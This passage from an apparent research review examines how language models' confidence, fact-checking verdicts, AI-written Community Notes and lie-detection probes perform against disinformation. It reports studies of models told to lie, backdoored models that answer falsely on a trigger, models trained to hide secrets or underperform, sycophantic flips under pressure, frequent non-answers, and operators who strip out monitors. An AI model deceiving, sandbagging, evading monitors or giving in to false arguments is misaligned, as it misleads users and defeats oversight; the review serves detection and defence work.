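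Popular myths are harder to detect, because a model may repeat a common claim every time it is asked. Its confidence would then reflect how common the claim is. The same could apply to state propaganda, such as the scripted Chinese news that Waight and colleagues found copied throughout a training dataset.

Web search can also make a chatbot's answers agree when the model knows nothing about the subject. When Guerra and colleagues planted pages about invented products, a chatbot had little else to read about them. Ten sampled answers based on the same planted page would probably agree with one another. Asking again with search turned off might show that the model lacks this knowledge. The table applies this reasoning to several kinds of false answer. The table's entries are inferred from how the methods work, and experiments on planted claims could prove some of them wrong.

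| Source of the false answer | Ten samples would probably | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| A guess about a rare fact | Disagree | Expressing doubt, looking it up or declining to answer |
| A myth the model has absorbed | Agree | Better training text or an outside check |
| Propaganda copied widely in the training text | Agree | Filtering the training text or an outside check |
| A planted page found by searching | Agree | Comparing the answer with one given without search, and checking who published the page |

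Self-monitoring will probably help more with accidental falsehoods than with those spread deliberately, because a propagandist who gets a claim into thousands of documents may make a model more confident in it. To check such claims, a chatbot needs evidence from outside the model and a way to judge whether that evidence is reliable.

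## Models as judges of other people's claims

A newsroom might show a model a post saying that a polling place has moved and ask whether that is true. The model's verdict is itself an answer it generates, so its confidence in the verdict has the same weaknesses as its confidence in any other answer. For example, it may confidently confirm a myth it learned in training.

### Truth, authorship and coordination

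"Disinformation detection" can refer to at least three tasks, and software that is good at one may be useless for another. The fake Israeli institute mostly copied articles from elsewhere, so a detector of machine-written text would have found little. The Kenyan tweets praising a minister were machine-written, but many expressed opinions that a fact-checker could not have called false.

| Question | Where the evidence is | What confidence can add |
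|---|---|---|
| Is the claim true? | Reliable sources, and what the model learned in training | A way to choose between giving a verdict, searching and asking a person |
| Did a machine write the text? | Patterns in the wording, or a hidden watermark | A reason not to accuse anyone when the text is short or heavily edited |
| Are the accounts coordinated? | Timing, shared links and registration details across many accounts | A ranking of which groups investigators should look at first |

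Self-monitoring helps least in finding coordinated accounts, because the evidence is outside both the text and the model. Puczyńska and Djenouri (2024), in *AI in disinformation detection*, report that security researchers were tracking over 2,000 fake accounts linked to Doppelganger, and that readers could reach its cloned news sites only through sponsored posts. A model that reads one of the articles gets no information about the accounts or the sponsored posts.

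A model that judges only whether claims are true will also miss true statements that mislead. In *The Psychology of Falsehood*, Nandi, Sundriyal and colleagues (2025) give the example of an accurate headline that said a doctor had died after a second dose of a vaccine but left out the cause of death.

### Recognizing machine-written text

Someone who suspects that an article is AI-generated might paste it into a chatbot and ask, "Did you write this?" The chatbot normally can't look up what it has written for other users, so it has to judge from the text. A model can calculate how likely it would have been to choose each word, and its own writing will usually score high. But a famous quotation or a plainly worded press release will also score high, and an operator can lower the score by having a different model rewrite the text. A confident "yes" is therefore weak evidence. The company's own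 records are much better evidence, and OpenAI and Anthropic used theirs to connect many posts to particular accounts.

Rewriting can also cause errors in false-news detectors. If most of the false stories in a detector's training examples are sloppy and sensational, it may learn to recognize sloppiness. Someone could then disguise a false story by having a model rewrite it in calm newspaper prose, much as DC Weekly did with articles from partisan sites. If most of the false examples are machine-written, the detector may flag an accurate report because a journalist used AI to translate it. Nandi and colleagues note that researchers have developed training methods that make detectors depend less on style.

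### Why most warnings can be wrong

False claims are usually a small share of what a platform has to check, so false alarms are a serious problem. Suppose 50 of 1,000 claims are false, and a checker catches 90% of the false claims but wrongly flags 10% of the true ones. It would flag 45 false claims and 95 true ones, so 95 of its 140 flags would be wrong.

The platform could require more confidence before the checker flags a claim. With the stricter threshold in the table, the checker catches 60% of the false claims and wrongly flags 2% of the true ones.

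| | Flags | Correct flags | Wrong flags | False claims missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold | 140 | 45 | 95 | 5 |
| Stricter threshold | 49 | 30 | 19 | 20 |

The stricter threshold removes four-fifths of the wrong flags but misses four times as many false claims. A compromise is to have people review the 91 claims that only the original threshold flags, 15 of which are false. They would read those instead of all 1,000, and if they judged them all correctly, the platform would catch 45 false claims with 19 wrong flags.

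The example also shows why an accuracy figure means little by itself. With the original threshold, the checker classifies 90% of the claims correctly. A program that called every claim true would be correct for 95% of them but catch none of the false ones. If half of the claims were false, the same checker would flag 500 claims, only 50 of them wrongly, so a test with many false claims can make a checker look more useful than it would be on an ordinary news feed.

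### Accuracy on claims that people have already checked

Many published results come from models that are now old. Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025), in *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, tested five models on 61,514 claims in 30 languages. GPT-4o was right about 73% of the claims it judged, the best result, but declined to judge 43%. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, declined only 10% and was right about 63% of the rest. Out of every 100 claims, the results were roughly:

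| | Right | Wrong | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42 | 15 | 43 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56 | 33 | 10 |

GPT-4o made less than half as many mistakes, but it also gave fewer correct verdicts. It may have refused to judge some claims because it was uncertain or because it was trained to avoid controversial subjects. All the models made more errors on claims stated as facts than on claims worded as opinions. The researchers excluded claims that depended on a picture or video, which are common on social media.

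Small models may also be the most overconfident. *Scaling Truth* (Qazi, Khan and colleagues, 2025) compared nine models on 5,000 claims in 47 languages and found that the smaller models were less accurate but more confident than the larger ones. A newsroom that can afford only a small model would get more mistakes, and the model's confidence would be less useful for spotting them.

Older models checked claims much more accurately when they had good evidence. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, gave 15 models more than 6,000 claims and asked them to reproduce PolitiFact's verdicts on its six-point scale. They scored the models with macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model finds the claims that deserve each label without overusing it. Without outside evidence, standard models scored about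 0.1 to 0.3, and versions of the same models that reason before answering scored only 0.06 higher on average. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50, but Gemini models with search did worse than those without it and almost never cited a source.

The models did best when the researchers gave them summaries of PolitiFact's articles, with GPT-4o reaching 0.90. Each summary included PolitiFact's verdict, and the correct summary was among the top three search results 96% of the time, so the models mainly had to find the right summary and repeat its verdict. That is useful when an old rumour returns, but it doesn't show that the models could check a new one. Web search gave models a similar advantage, since GPT-4o's search version linked to the original PolitiFact article in 46% of its answers.

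Newer models contain much more factual knowledge. *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* (Yang, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 95 claims about subjects such as science, history, medicine and common misconceptions. The model judged 92 correctly without tools and 93 with web search. These claims are probably easier to judge than breaking news, because the answers have been in print for years. Chatbots with web access did much worse on the state-backed false stories in NPR's 2026 test.

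Recent models also disagree about claims submitted by real users. Lenz's *Beyond Benchmarks*, a study by a fact-checking company, had five leading models rate 1,000 such claims on a five-point scale from true to false. The models gave differing ratings to 63% of the claims. If each claim has one correct rating, the models must have been wrong on nearly 13% of claims on average, and possibly many more. Some of the disagreements may have been minor, such as "true" against "mostly true".

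### Choosing between a verdict, a search and a person

A fact-checking model can use its confidence to decide what to do with each claim. If it is confident that a polling place hasn't moved, it gives a verdict. If it is unsure, it searches the county's website. If the website is out of date or contradicts another official page, it passes the claim to a person, along with the evidence it found. Searching only when unsure saves time and keeps irrelevant pages out of the model's input, but the model won't search when it is confident that a myth is true.

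Yang tested a version of this system in which GPT-5.4 always gathered evidence before answering. It could search the web and academic papers or run code, for up to eight rounds. It then answered "confirmed", "refuted" or "uncertain". The model decided whether it had enough evidence, without a separate formula for confidence.

This system judged 87 claims correctly and 2 incorrectly, and called 6 uncertain. Ordinary web search also made 2 errors but left no claims undecided, so the option to abstain didn't reduce the number of errors. Ordinary search must have judged at least four of the six uncertain claims correctly. The model did seem to abstain in response to weak evidence, since five of those six claims relied on web pages, news or forums. With so few errors, the test can't show much about whether abstention prevents them.

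Deferring to a person looks more useful where models make more mistakes. *HARISSA* (2026) tested this with a language model small enough to run on a user's device. On medical exam questions, the system sent a person the 8.7% of answers it rated least likely to be right. These included 32% of the wrong answers, nearly four times as many as a random selection of the same size would have, but the rest of the wrong answers still reached the user.

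Passing on a difficult question helps only if the person or model that receives it can do better. Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, had small models hand their least confident answers to larger ones. They measured how well low confidence picked out the errors that the larger model would correct, using AUROC, for which 0.5 is chance. The average was 0.71 for identifying a text's topic and 0.61 for reading comprehension, but only 0.51 for questions that tested knowledge and reasoning. On those questions the small models were often confident and wrong, and the larger ones, with only 3 to 4 billion parameters, got fewer than 30% right.

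A confidence threshold set on ordinary questions may also let through many confident errors about popular myths. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) found that small models, whatever their size, stated a median confidence between 80% and 100% on every test. Larger models were better calibrated because they got more answers right, not because they expressed more doubt. For Qwen2.5-7B, the best correction factor for stated confidence, where 1 means no change, was 0.97 on school science questions. It was 8.94 on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, so the model's confidence there needed a drastic reduction.

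### Less reliable confidence outside English

Models are trained on less text in most other languages than in English, and their confidence doesn't fully adjust for this. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) tested 25 models on matching questions in English and 13 other languages. Accuracy was lower than in English by 3.5 percentage points on average, by 7.3 points in Swahili and by 7.8 in Tamil. Confidence generally fell less than accuracy, so a confidence threshold chosen in English would accept more wrong answers in these languages.

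The gap between English and other languages was often larger in smaller or older models. *Beyond the Final Layer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that Llama 3's average calibration error was 4.6% in English and 23.1% in other languages. Its discrimination, measured by AUROC, fell from 0.80 to 0.64. Training on more languages seems to help with calibration. Qwen3's training text covered 119 languages, and its calibration error was only 1.6 points higher outside English, although its AUROC still fell from 0.82 to 0.73.

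In some languages, a low calibration error hides weak discrimination. Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*, measured how likely a model found the words of a statement after an introduction describing it as factual (*q*₁), and after one describing it as not factual (*q*₀). The evidence that the statement is true is then:

evidence = log *q*₁ − log *q*₀

A positive number counts in favour of the statement, and a standard formula turns it into a probability. The researchers applied this to translations of the same true and false statements:

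| | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.158 | 0.78 | 0.231 |
| Hindi | 0.060 | 0.58 | 0.248 |
| Thai | 0.064 | 0.60 | 0.246 |

The method's calibration error is lowest in Hindi, but its Brier scores in Hindi and Thai are very close to 0.25, the score it would get by giving every statement a 50% chance of being true. It was probably giving most statements in these languages a probability near 50%, which is of little use to a fact-checker.

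Some of the difference between languages may be because the same question is harder for a model outside English, and models tend to be overconfident on hard questions. To separate the effect of language from that of difficulty, *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026), a study of 16 African languages, randomly discards correct English answers until accuracy is equal.

Deferral can also be uneven across languages. When Hossen and colleagues applied one confidence ranking to English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu together, the share of questions deferred to the larger model differed between languages by up to 30 points. Setting the same quota for each language removed the gap with little loss of accuracy.

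### AI-written notes on X

On X, volunteers can propose short notes, usually with sources, to correct misleading posts. Other volunteers rate these Community Notes, and X shows a note publicly only if people who usually disagree find it helpful. Since September 2025, AI programs have also been able to propose notes, but people still rate them.

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran one of these programs for three months. A Grok model searched the web and X for evidence, and GPT-5-mini then decided whether to write a note. It skipped about 29% of the posts because they were unlikely to mislead anyone and about 7% because there was too little evidence. The program published 1,614 notes, which the researchers compared with 1,332 notes people had written on the same posts.

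Politically neutral and left-leaning raters scored the AI notes about 10 points higher out of 100 than the human ones, while right-leaning raters scored them only about one point higher. Raters who liked a note were more likely to praise its sources and neutral language if AI wrote it. But raters who criticized the notes called AI and human ones incorrect about equally often, so the AI's higher scores don't show that it made fewer factual errors.

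Critics were also more likely to call an AI note unnecessary (37%, compared with 26% for human notes). The model had often treated a joke or an opinion as a factual claim. Its advantage was clearest on posts about health and conspiracy theories, and it had little or none on posts about AI-generated content. Li and Bakker suggest adding tools for those posts, such as reverse image search or Google's SynthID, which checks for a hidden watermark.

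Only 13% of the AI notes became public, compared with 18% of the human notes. This comparison is unfair to the AI because X let it see posts only after enough users had flagged them, so its notes came later, and later notes collect fewer ratings. When the researchers counted only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes had slightly higher helpfulness scores, and the shares of AI and human notes that would have become public did not differ significantly.

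X's own AI writer uses predictions more extensively. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes how it chooses posts that are likely to get a helpful note, drafts notes with two Grok models, and withholds drafts that it predicts volunteers will reject. After publication, it can delete a note based on as few as three ratings. In June 2026, it processed 116,599 posts from the largest feed after the first filter. It drafted notes for 76,787 of them and submitted notes on 8,981. Of those 8,981 posts, 946 received a note that volunteers judged helpful.

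The writer produced 41% of all proposed notes that month and 52% of those that became public, but used only 22% of the volunteers' ratings. Predicting which notes would succeed saved the volunteers a lot of work. However, the system predicts approval rather than truth, so it could score a correct note badly if one political side dislikes it, or an incorrect note well if both sides believe it. The study, by X's own team, doesn't test whether the published notes were accurate. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) cites a study in which medical professionals judged 98% of notes on COVID-19 vaccines accurate, but that was before AI writers joined.

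Notes also miss most posts that people want checked. *Fact-check?* (2026) examined 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok about and found that 84.4% had no note of any kind. Grok typically replied within a minute, whereas notes have historically appeared after about 80% of a post's engagement was over. Volunteers had written 2,981 notes saying that a post was accurate, but X's rules keep all such notes hidden. Grok can tell a user that a post is true, but volunteers don't have to approve its reply first.

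AI's share of the notes has grown quickly. The Columbia Journalism Review reported an early count in which eight AI accounts wrote 5% to 10% of the notes that became visible each day. By May 2026, Indicator put the share at about half and warned that power over the notes was passing to "a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers". A mistake in one widely used program could now affect thousands of proposed notes at once. Something similar happened in May 2025, when a single altered instruction affected Grok's replies. Volunteers could still vote the faulty notes down if they recognized the mistake.

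## Models told to lie or pressed with false arguments

If an operative tells a model to write a false polling notice, the model may still rate the notice as false when asked. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) looked for this in three open models: Qwen3-32B, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4.7-Flash. After each answer, the model rated how likely the answer was to be true and how firmly it could defend the answer if challenged.

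When the researchers asked for false answers, the average truth rating was between 5% and 12%, where 5% was the lowest possible score. The average rating for defending the same answers was between 21% and 52%. On a set of ethical dilemmas, telling Qwen to report the highest confidence it could justify raised only the defence rating, from 44% to 85%. The defence rating matters to a disinformation operative because, in 78% of comparisons between two deceptive answers to the same question, readers said they would be more likely to follow the one with the higher defence rating.

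A model might give its answer a low truth rating only because it was told to write something false. To check, the researchers showed the finished answers to the same model in a new conversation without that instruction. Qwen and GPT-OSS again gave their false answers to the dilemmas truth ratings of about 5%. On two other tests the ratings rose, but only to between 7% and 27%.

The truth rating also helped to find deception that nobody had asked for. In scenarios that only put the model under pressure, it separated deceptive answers from others with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.88 for Qwen and 0.72 to 0.83 for GLM (0.5 is chance). Another AI model judged which answers were deceptive, so its mistakes affect these figures.

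The method failed on some models whose training had taught them the false answers. Other researchers had trained several models to answer yes/no questions wrongly whenever a message contained a trigger, such as a woman's name. Two of these models rated their false answers 84% and 87% likely to be true. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that developers can condition a model to output falsehoods that have little to do with what it believes. An operative who trains a model on false articles might therefore end up with one that rates its own false claims as true.

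### Asking a model whether it lied

*Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (Joglekar et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 to write a confession after its answer, stating whether it had followed its instructions and the company's rules. The reward for the confession depended only on its honesty and did not affect the reward for the answer, so hiding a violation earned the model no extra reward. The model often admitted deliberate violations, and training modestly improved its confessions, but this ability did not extend to hallucinations.

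This method is harder to apply when an operative tells a model to lie. The model has followed its instructions, so an honest confession exposes the lie only if the developer's own rules forbid it.

Large models can sometimes identify their lies without such training. For *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 examples in which models had either contradicted their earlier answers under pressure or stayed truthful. When simply asked, Qwen3-235B told the two apart with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99, while small models performed near chance. Some transcripts included an order to lie, which makes a lie easy to spot. Models also did better when asked whether "the AI" had lied than when asked "Did you lie?", perhaps because a model playing a part tends to stay in character.

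The researchers then trained models from the smaller Gemma 3 family to answer the question. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie in the training examples, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds. For instance, training on factual lies did not help with role-play. The models had apparently learned to recognize particular kinds of lie, and an operative can use kinds that were not in the training examples.

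### Probes for knowing falsehoods

A probe reads the model's internal activity rather than relying on its answers about itself, but it can also learn to detect something other than lying. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) tested two probes and a classifier based on token probabilities. It scored them by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so guessing scores 0.5. On models told to lie about trivia, the three detectors' median scores were between 0.81 and 0.85.

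The researchers then trained models to keep secrets. One treated every user as a woman, using feminine word forms when it translated their sentences into French, but denied knowing the user's gender. On such models, the median scores fell to between 0.50 and 0.65. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but the researchers had kept only lies that were visible in that reasoning.

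Larger probes with more varied training data have since done better. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained such a probe on 163,016 conversations of 28 kinds. They define a knowing falsehood as a statement that the model believes to be false. On eight models with secret goals, seven of them from the earlier study, the AUROC was above 0.90 for five, 0.81 and 0.83 for the two with secrets about gender, and 0.63 for the one that hid its skill at mathematics. The detectors in the earlier study had medians of 0.62 to 0.75, though the two studies selected their lies differently. The probe's complexity may not explain the improvement, because comparing the probabilities the model gave to "yes" and "no" after a question about its honesty worked about as well.

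Their test on political censorship, which is closer to disinformation, used 90 sensitive questions from *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026), on which models developed in China are known to make false statements. The probes separated false answers from truthful ones with an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. This suggests that the models had not simply absorbed the official line as true. However, the researchers used only answers that another AI model rated as almost certainly false or almost certainly truthful, and propaganda that mixes truth and falsehood would be harder to classify.

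### Why obedience can look like honesty

An operative can also give a model a character to play. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models answer as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, including a conspiracy theorist who thinks the moon landing was staged. Most earlier probes still seemed to work on Llama 3.3 70B, with an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.94.

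But all the false answers came after a prompt describing a character, and all the true ones after an ordinary prompt, so a probe could tell them apart by recognizing the prompt. When the researchers put both kinds of answer after the character's prompt, the "Did you lie?" probe designed by Cooney and colleagues fell from 0.90 to 0.33, meaning it tended to score the conspiracy theorist's claims as more honest than the true answers.

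von Klinski and colleagues traced part of the problem to obedience. Chatbots learn in training both to follow instructions and to be honest, so in most examples a lie is also a breach of instructions. In one of their tests, the correct sum broke a formatting rule and the wrong sum followed it. All but one of the older probes scored the wrong sum as more honest, and the exception was unreliable elsewhere. This is a serious flaw for catching disinformation, since a model that lies for an operative is being obedient. The researchers' own probe learned from examples in which the instructions required a wrong answer, and it scored 0.976 with the characters. They expect that there are other misleading cues they haven't found.

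A single probe may not suit every lie. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes on pairs of instructions, one honest and one dishonest, and found that the wording of the pair explained about 71% of the variation in performance. With the small model Gemma 2 9B, a standard probe scored 0.84 on a disinformation test but 0.37 on lies told under pressure about known facts. The best-matched wording raised these scores to 0.90 and 0.70. The researchers picked the best match after seeing the results, so these figures are closer to an upper limit than a prediction of how well the probes would do on new lies.

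### False alarms at a realistic threshold

A probe can also have a high AUROC but a low detection rate when few false alarms are allowed. A probe in *AgentDecept* (2026) distinguished falsified reports by AI agents with an AUROC of 0.979. At a false-alarm rate of 2% on neutral turns, it caught 56.8% of the falsified reports, and at 1% it caught only 18.9%. A company that screened a million honest turns a day would still get 10,000 false alarms at the 1% rate.

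Small errors in setting a probe's threshold can also change how many lies it catches. One well-known probe had reportedly caught at least 96% of lies with a 1% false-alarm rate. After Cooney and colleagues corrected how its threshold had been set, it caught 73.2%.

### Misleading statements that are true

These methods look for false statements, so they largely cannot detect paltering, which is misleading people with true statements. Hollinsworth and colleagues exclude such statements from what their probes aim to detect. The results in *AgentDecept* are consistent with this limit. Detection at a 2% false-alarm rate fell from 56.8% to 35.9% when the targets included concealment and evasive wording as well as falsification.

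Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, tested three small models on 97 questions, each with an honest answer, a lie and an answer that misled without being false. For a question about what a hippopotamus eats, for example, the misleading answer was that most African predators hunt medium-sized prey. After seeing two examples, Gemma 2 9B picked the misleading answer for 74 of the 97 questions and Llama 3.1 8B for 67, so even small models can mislead without lying when asked to.

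Berger then trained probes to tell true statements from false ones, and checked how often they flagged each kind of answer:

| What the probe learned from | Lies flagged | Misleading true answers flagged | Honest answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single statements | 79–84% | 47–57% | 18–28% |
| Questions with their answers | 65–84% | 64–83% | 5–19% |

Training on questions and answers helped considerably. But the remark about predators doesn't answer the question about hippos, so the second kind of probe may partly have been detecting irrelevance. Someone skilled at misleading with true statements stays on topic, as the post about the flooded library does.

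A monitor would need to predict what readers will conclude from that post to catch it. Berger suggests looking inside models for representations of what other people believe. If a model represents both that the library is open and that readers will think it is closed, a probe could in principle detect the mismatch. Instructing the model to be truthful, as Costello and colleagues did, reduces false claims but doesn't require the model to compare the facts with what readers will believe.

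### Arguing a model out of a correct answer

A model can also answer correctly at first, then switch to a wrong answer when a user disputes it. A voter who has seen the false notice might insist to a chatbot that the polling place has moved, and if the chatbot agrees, it will seem to confirm the rumour. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, tested how easily models change their answers in this way. They asked six models yes/no questions about general facts, medical research and whether social media posts were hateful. For each question, GPT-4o wrote up to four messages arguing for the wrong answer, using repetition, logic, claims of credibility or emotion.

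After each message, the researchers asked the question again separately, so that they wouldn't mistake a polite reply for a change of answer. The table shows the percentage of questions on which a model had not switched from a right answer to a wrong one after four messages.

| Model | General facts | Medical research | Hateful posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.0 | 42.9 | 88.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 57.9 | 28.8 | 61.1 |
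| Qwen 2.5 72B | 60.7 | 17.2 | 19.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45.3 | 12.7 | 7.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 8.9 | 4.7 | 45.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.3 | 1.5 | 4.7 |

Model size was a poor predictor of resistance, since the smaller Qwen model resisted much better than the larger one on two of the three subjects. On average, the models resisted least on the medical questions. If anything, the scores overstate the models' resistance, because a model that answered wrongly from the start can't switch from right to wrong, and the formula counts it as having resisted.

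In people, stating an attitude repeatedly tends to strengthen it. Huang and colleagues therefore had the models rate their confidence from 0 to 5 with each answer, expecting this might help them resist. Instead, average resistance fell in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and subject, and models gave in sooner. Qwen 2.5 7B's resistance on hateful posts fell from 61.1% to 4.9%. The two weakest models on general facts, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.2 3B, mostly improved.

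When a model eventually gave in, its confidence rating started at about 4.2 and fell with each message. A chatbot's operator could treat a falling rating as a sign that the model is about to give in, but asking for ratings during the conversation may make the model more likely to do so. The researchers recommend measuring uncertainty separately, which repeated sampling or a probe would allow.

They also tried two defences on questions where the models had earlier given in. One was an instruction to maintain correct answers despite persuasive arguments. The other was retraining on 400 examples, followed by a test on 100 more.

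| Model | No defence | Instruction | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.1 | 95.0 | 98.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 35.7 | 72.1 | 79.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 33.1 | 59.5 | 63.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 39.2 | 41.8 | 41.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.1 | 39.2 | 13.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.1 | 24.5 | 11.5 |

Retraining almost solved the problem for GPT-4o-mini but barely helped the Llama models. These results aren't quite comparable, because the researchers retrained GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's own service and the others with a cheaper technique. For most models, a one-sentence instruction worked about as well as retraining, or better.

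Every argument in the test was for a wrong answer, so a model that never changed its answer would have scored 100%. A useful chatbot should keep its answer when a voter repeats a rumour but change it when the voter quotes a new notice from the county. The test can't distinguish such a chatbot from one that never changes its answer. It also included none of the leading models, and all six it did include are now old, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often today's chatbots would give in.

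### Who controls the monitor

A company that runs a chatbot wants it to resist false arguments and so has reason to keep such defences on, while an operative who wants a model to lie has reason to turn them off. Only whoever runs a model can record its internal activity for a probe, and a confession goes to whoever requests it. An operative with downloadable weights can leave out the probe, the confession request and any truth constraint, and can retrain the model if it refuses as GPT-5.2 did.

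Such an operative would lose little by giving up the best hosted models. GPT-3 was good enough for DC Weekly, and many models that anyone can download are now far better.

Someone else, such as a social media platform, could try to run the monitor by having its own model process posts. The probe in *AgentDecept* worked in a similar way, reading the activity of GLM-4.7-Flash as it processed text that Google's Gemini had produced. But the signal would then depend on what the platform's model already knows or can tell from the text. Hollinsworth and colleagues show this limit with two models that both deny having the same secret goal. Only one of them is lying, and a reader can't tell which from the words.

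The usual reply is that hosted services still account for much of the use, and the known cases partly support this. The Iranian institutions got around Anthropic's block to use Claude, although they could have downloaded another model. DC Weekly also relied on a hosted model. Convenience evidently matters even to state-backed operators. But we can't tell from these cases what share of operations use hosted models, because the companies that host them reported most of the cases.

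The record also suggests that a lie detector on a hosted service would have found little in the many requests that involved no false statements, but far more in the Bangladeshi operation's 300 or more invented news stories. If the strict setting in *AgentDecept* worked equally well on single news stories, it would flag about 57 of the 300, compared with about 3 of 300 honest texts from an ordinary user. Investigators could therefore use a probe to identify suspicious accounts even if it were too weak to judge a single article.

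Probes could wrongly flag novelists' accounts, since Natarajan and colleagues report that probes often flag fiction and role-play as deceptive. Investigators would need other evidence, such as where an account's texts ended up. AI companies could measure how much probes help now by running them on stored conversations from accounts they have banned for influence operations and from a random sample of other accounts.

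Monitoring by the company that hosts a model doesn't help if that company tells the model to lie. When someone at xAI changed Grok's instructions in May 2025, alerts from any internal monitor would have gone to xAI, the company whose prompt was at fault. A company that covertly steered its chatbot, as Velez and colleagues did in their trial, could ignore its own probe.

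## What people do when they see a model's confidence or verdict

A company could warn its users by showing them a verdict on a claim, a percentage, or a hedge such as "I think". The warning helps only if people rely on the model more when it is right than when it is wrong. They usually have little else to judge it by, because few people find out whether a chatbot's answer was correct. Without that feedback, participants in a study by Jones and colleagues kept following an assistant that had been wrong every time.

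### ChatGPT's fact-checks of political headlines

*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2024) showed 2,159 American adults 40 real political headlines, half of them true. Some participants said whether they believed each headline, and others said whether they would share it. Within each group, some saw fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5, some could click to see them, some saw fact-checks by people, and some saw none. ChatGPT 3.5 is an old model, so the experiment's accuracy figures are out of date, but people's reactions to the verdicts are still informative.

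ChatGPT labeled 18 of the 20 false headlines as false (90%) and gave uncertain answers on the other two. It did much worse on the true headlines, giving uncertain answers on 13 (65%), labeling four as false and confirming only three.

Seeing ChatGPT's verdicts did not improve truth discernment. The gap between belief in true and false headlines shrank by 4.5 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, and the gap for sharing hardly changed. Fact-checks by people widened the gaps by 18 points for belief and 9 for sharing, mainly because participants accepted more of the true headlines. ChatGPT confirmed so few of the true headlines that it could hardly have had the same effect.

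The average also hides some harmful effects. The table compares people who saw ChatGPT's verdicts with people who saw no fact-checks.

| Headline | ChatGPT's verdict | Headlines | Change in belief | Change in willingness to share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 3 | Not significant | +11.1 points |
| True | Unsure | 13 | Not significant | Not significant |
| True | False | 4 | −12.8 points | Not significant |
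| False | Unsure | 2 | +9.1 points | +9.8 points |
| False | False | 18 | Not significant | Not significant |

The finding that an "unsure" verdict increased belief in false headlines comes from only two headlines. Participants saw ChatGPT call many other headlines false, so they may have taken "unsure" to mean "probably not false". That would have been a sensible guess, because 13 of the 15 headlines it was unsure about were true. Someone who rejected only the headlines ChatGPT called false would have judged 34 of the 40 correctly, but participants had no way of learning how often "unsure" headlines were true.

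People who could choose whether to see ChatGPT's verdicts looked at slightly more than half of them. When they looked, they were 29 points more likely to believe a false headline, even though ChatGPT had correctly called it false. This doesn't show that seeing the verdict increased their belief, since they may have chosen to check headlines they already found plausible.

### Wrong verdicts with explanations

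A fact-checking model can also explain its verdict, which is a problem if someone has told it to mislead. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had 1,192 Americans rate news headlines or trivia from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). Participants then saw a verdict from GPT-3, which was deliberately wrong about half the time, and could revise their rating. Some saw only "This is TRUE" or "This is FALSE", while others also saw an explanation.

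A wrong verdict without an explanation raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding an explanation increased these effects by 0.32 and 0.72 points, respectively.

Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. The researchers suggest the deceptive ones may have been more novel or emotional. A simpler possibility is that honest explanations more often agreed with what people already thought, so their ratings had less room to change.

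People who did well on a test of reflective thinking were not significantly better protected against deceptive explanations. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline were slightly more likely to believe it after a deceptive explanation. Belief in false headlines was about 0.35 points lower when the explanation did not support the verdict, even if its facts were true. In one such explanation, GPT-3 defended a false headline about an event called "Abort-a-Palooza" by citing a bus tour with a different name.

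The trivia results deserve less weight. In one example, the paper treats "The black box in a plane is black" as true and an explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are orange.

### Hedged and confident wording

Even when nobody has told a model to mislead, its wording often doesn't show readers which answers to doubt. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people how likely answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini were to be right. The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78, where 0.5 is chance. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only 0.59 to 0.60. Longer explanations made them more confident in the answers but no better at telling which were right.

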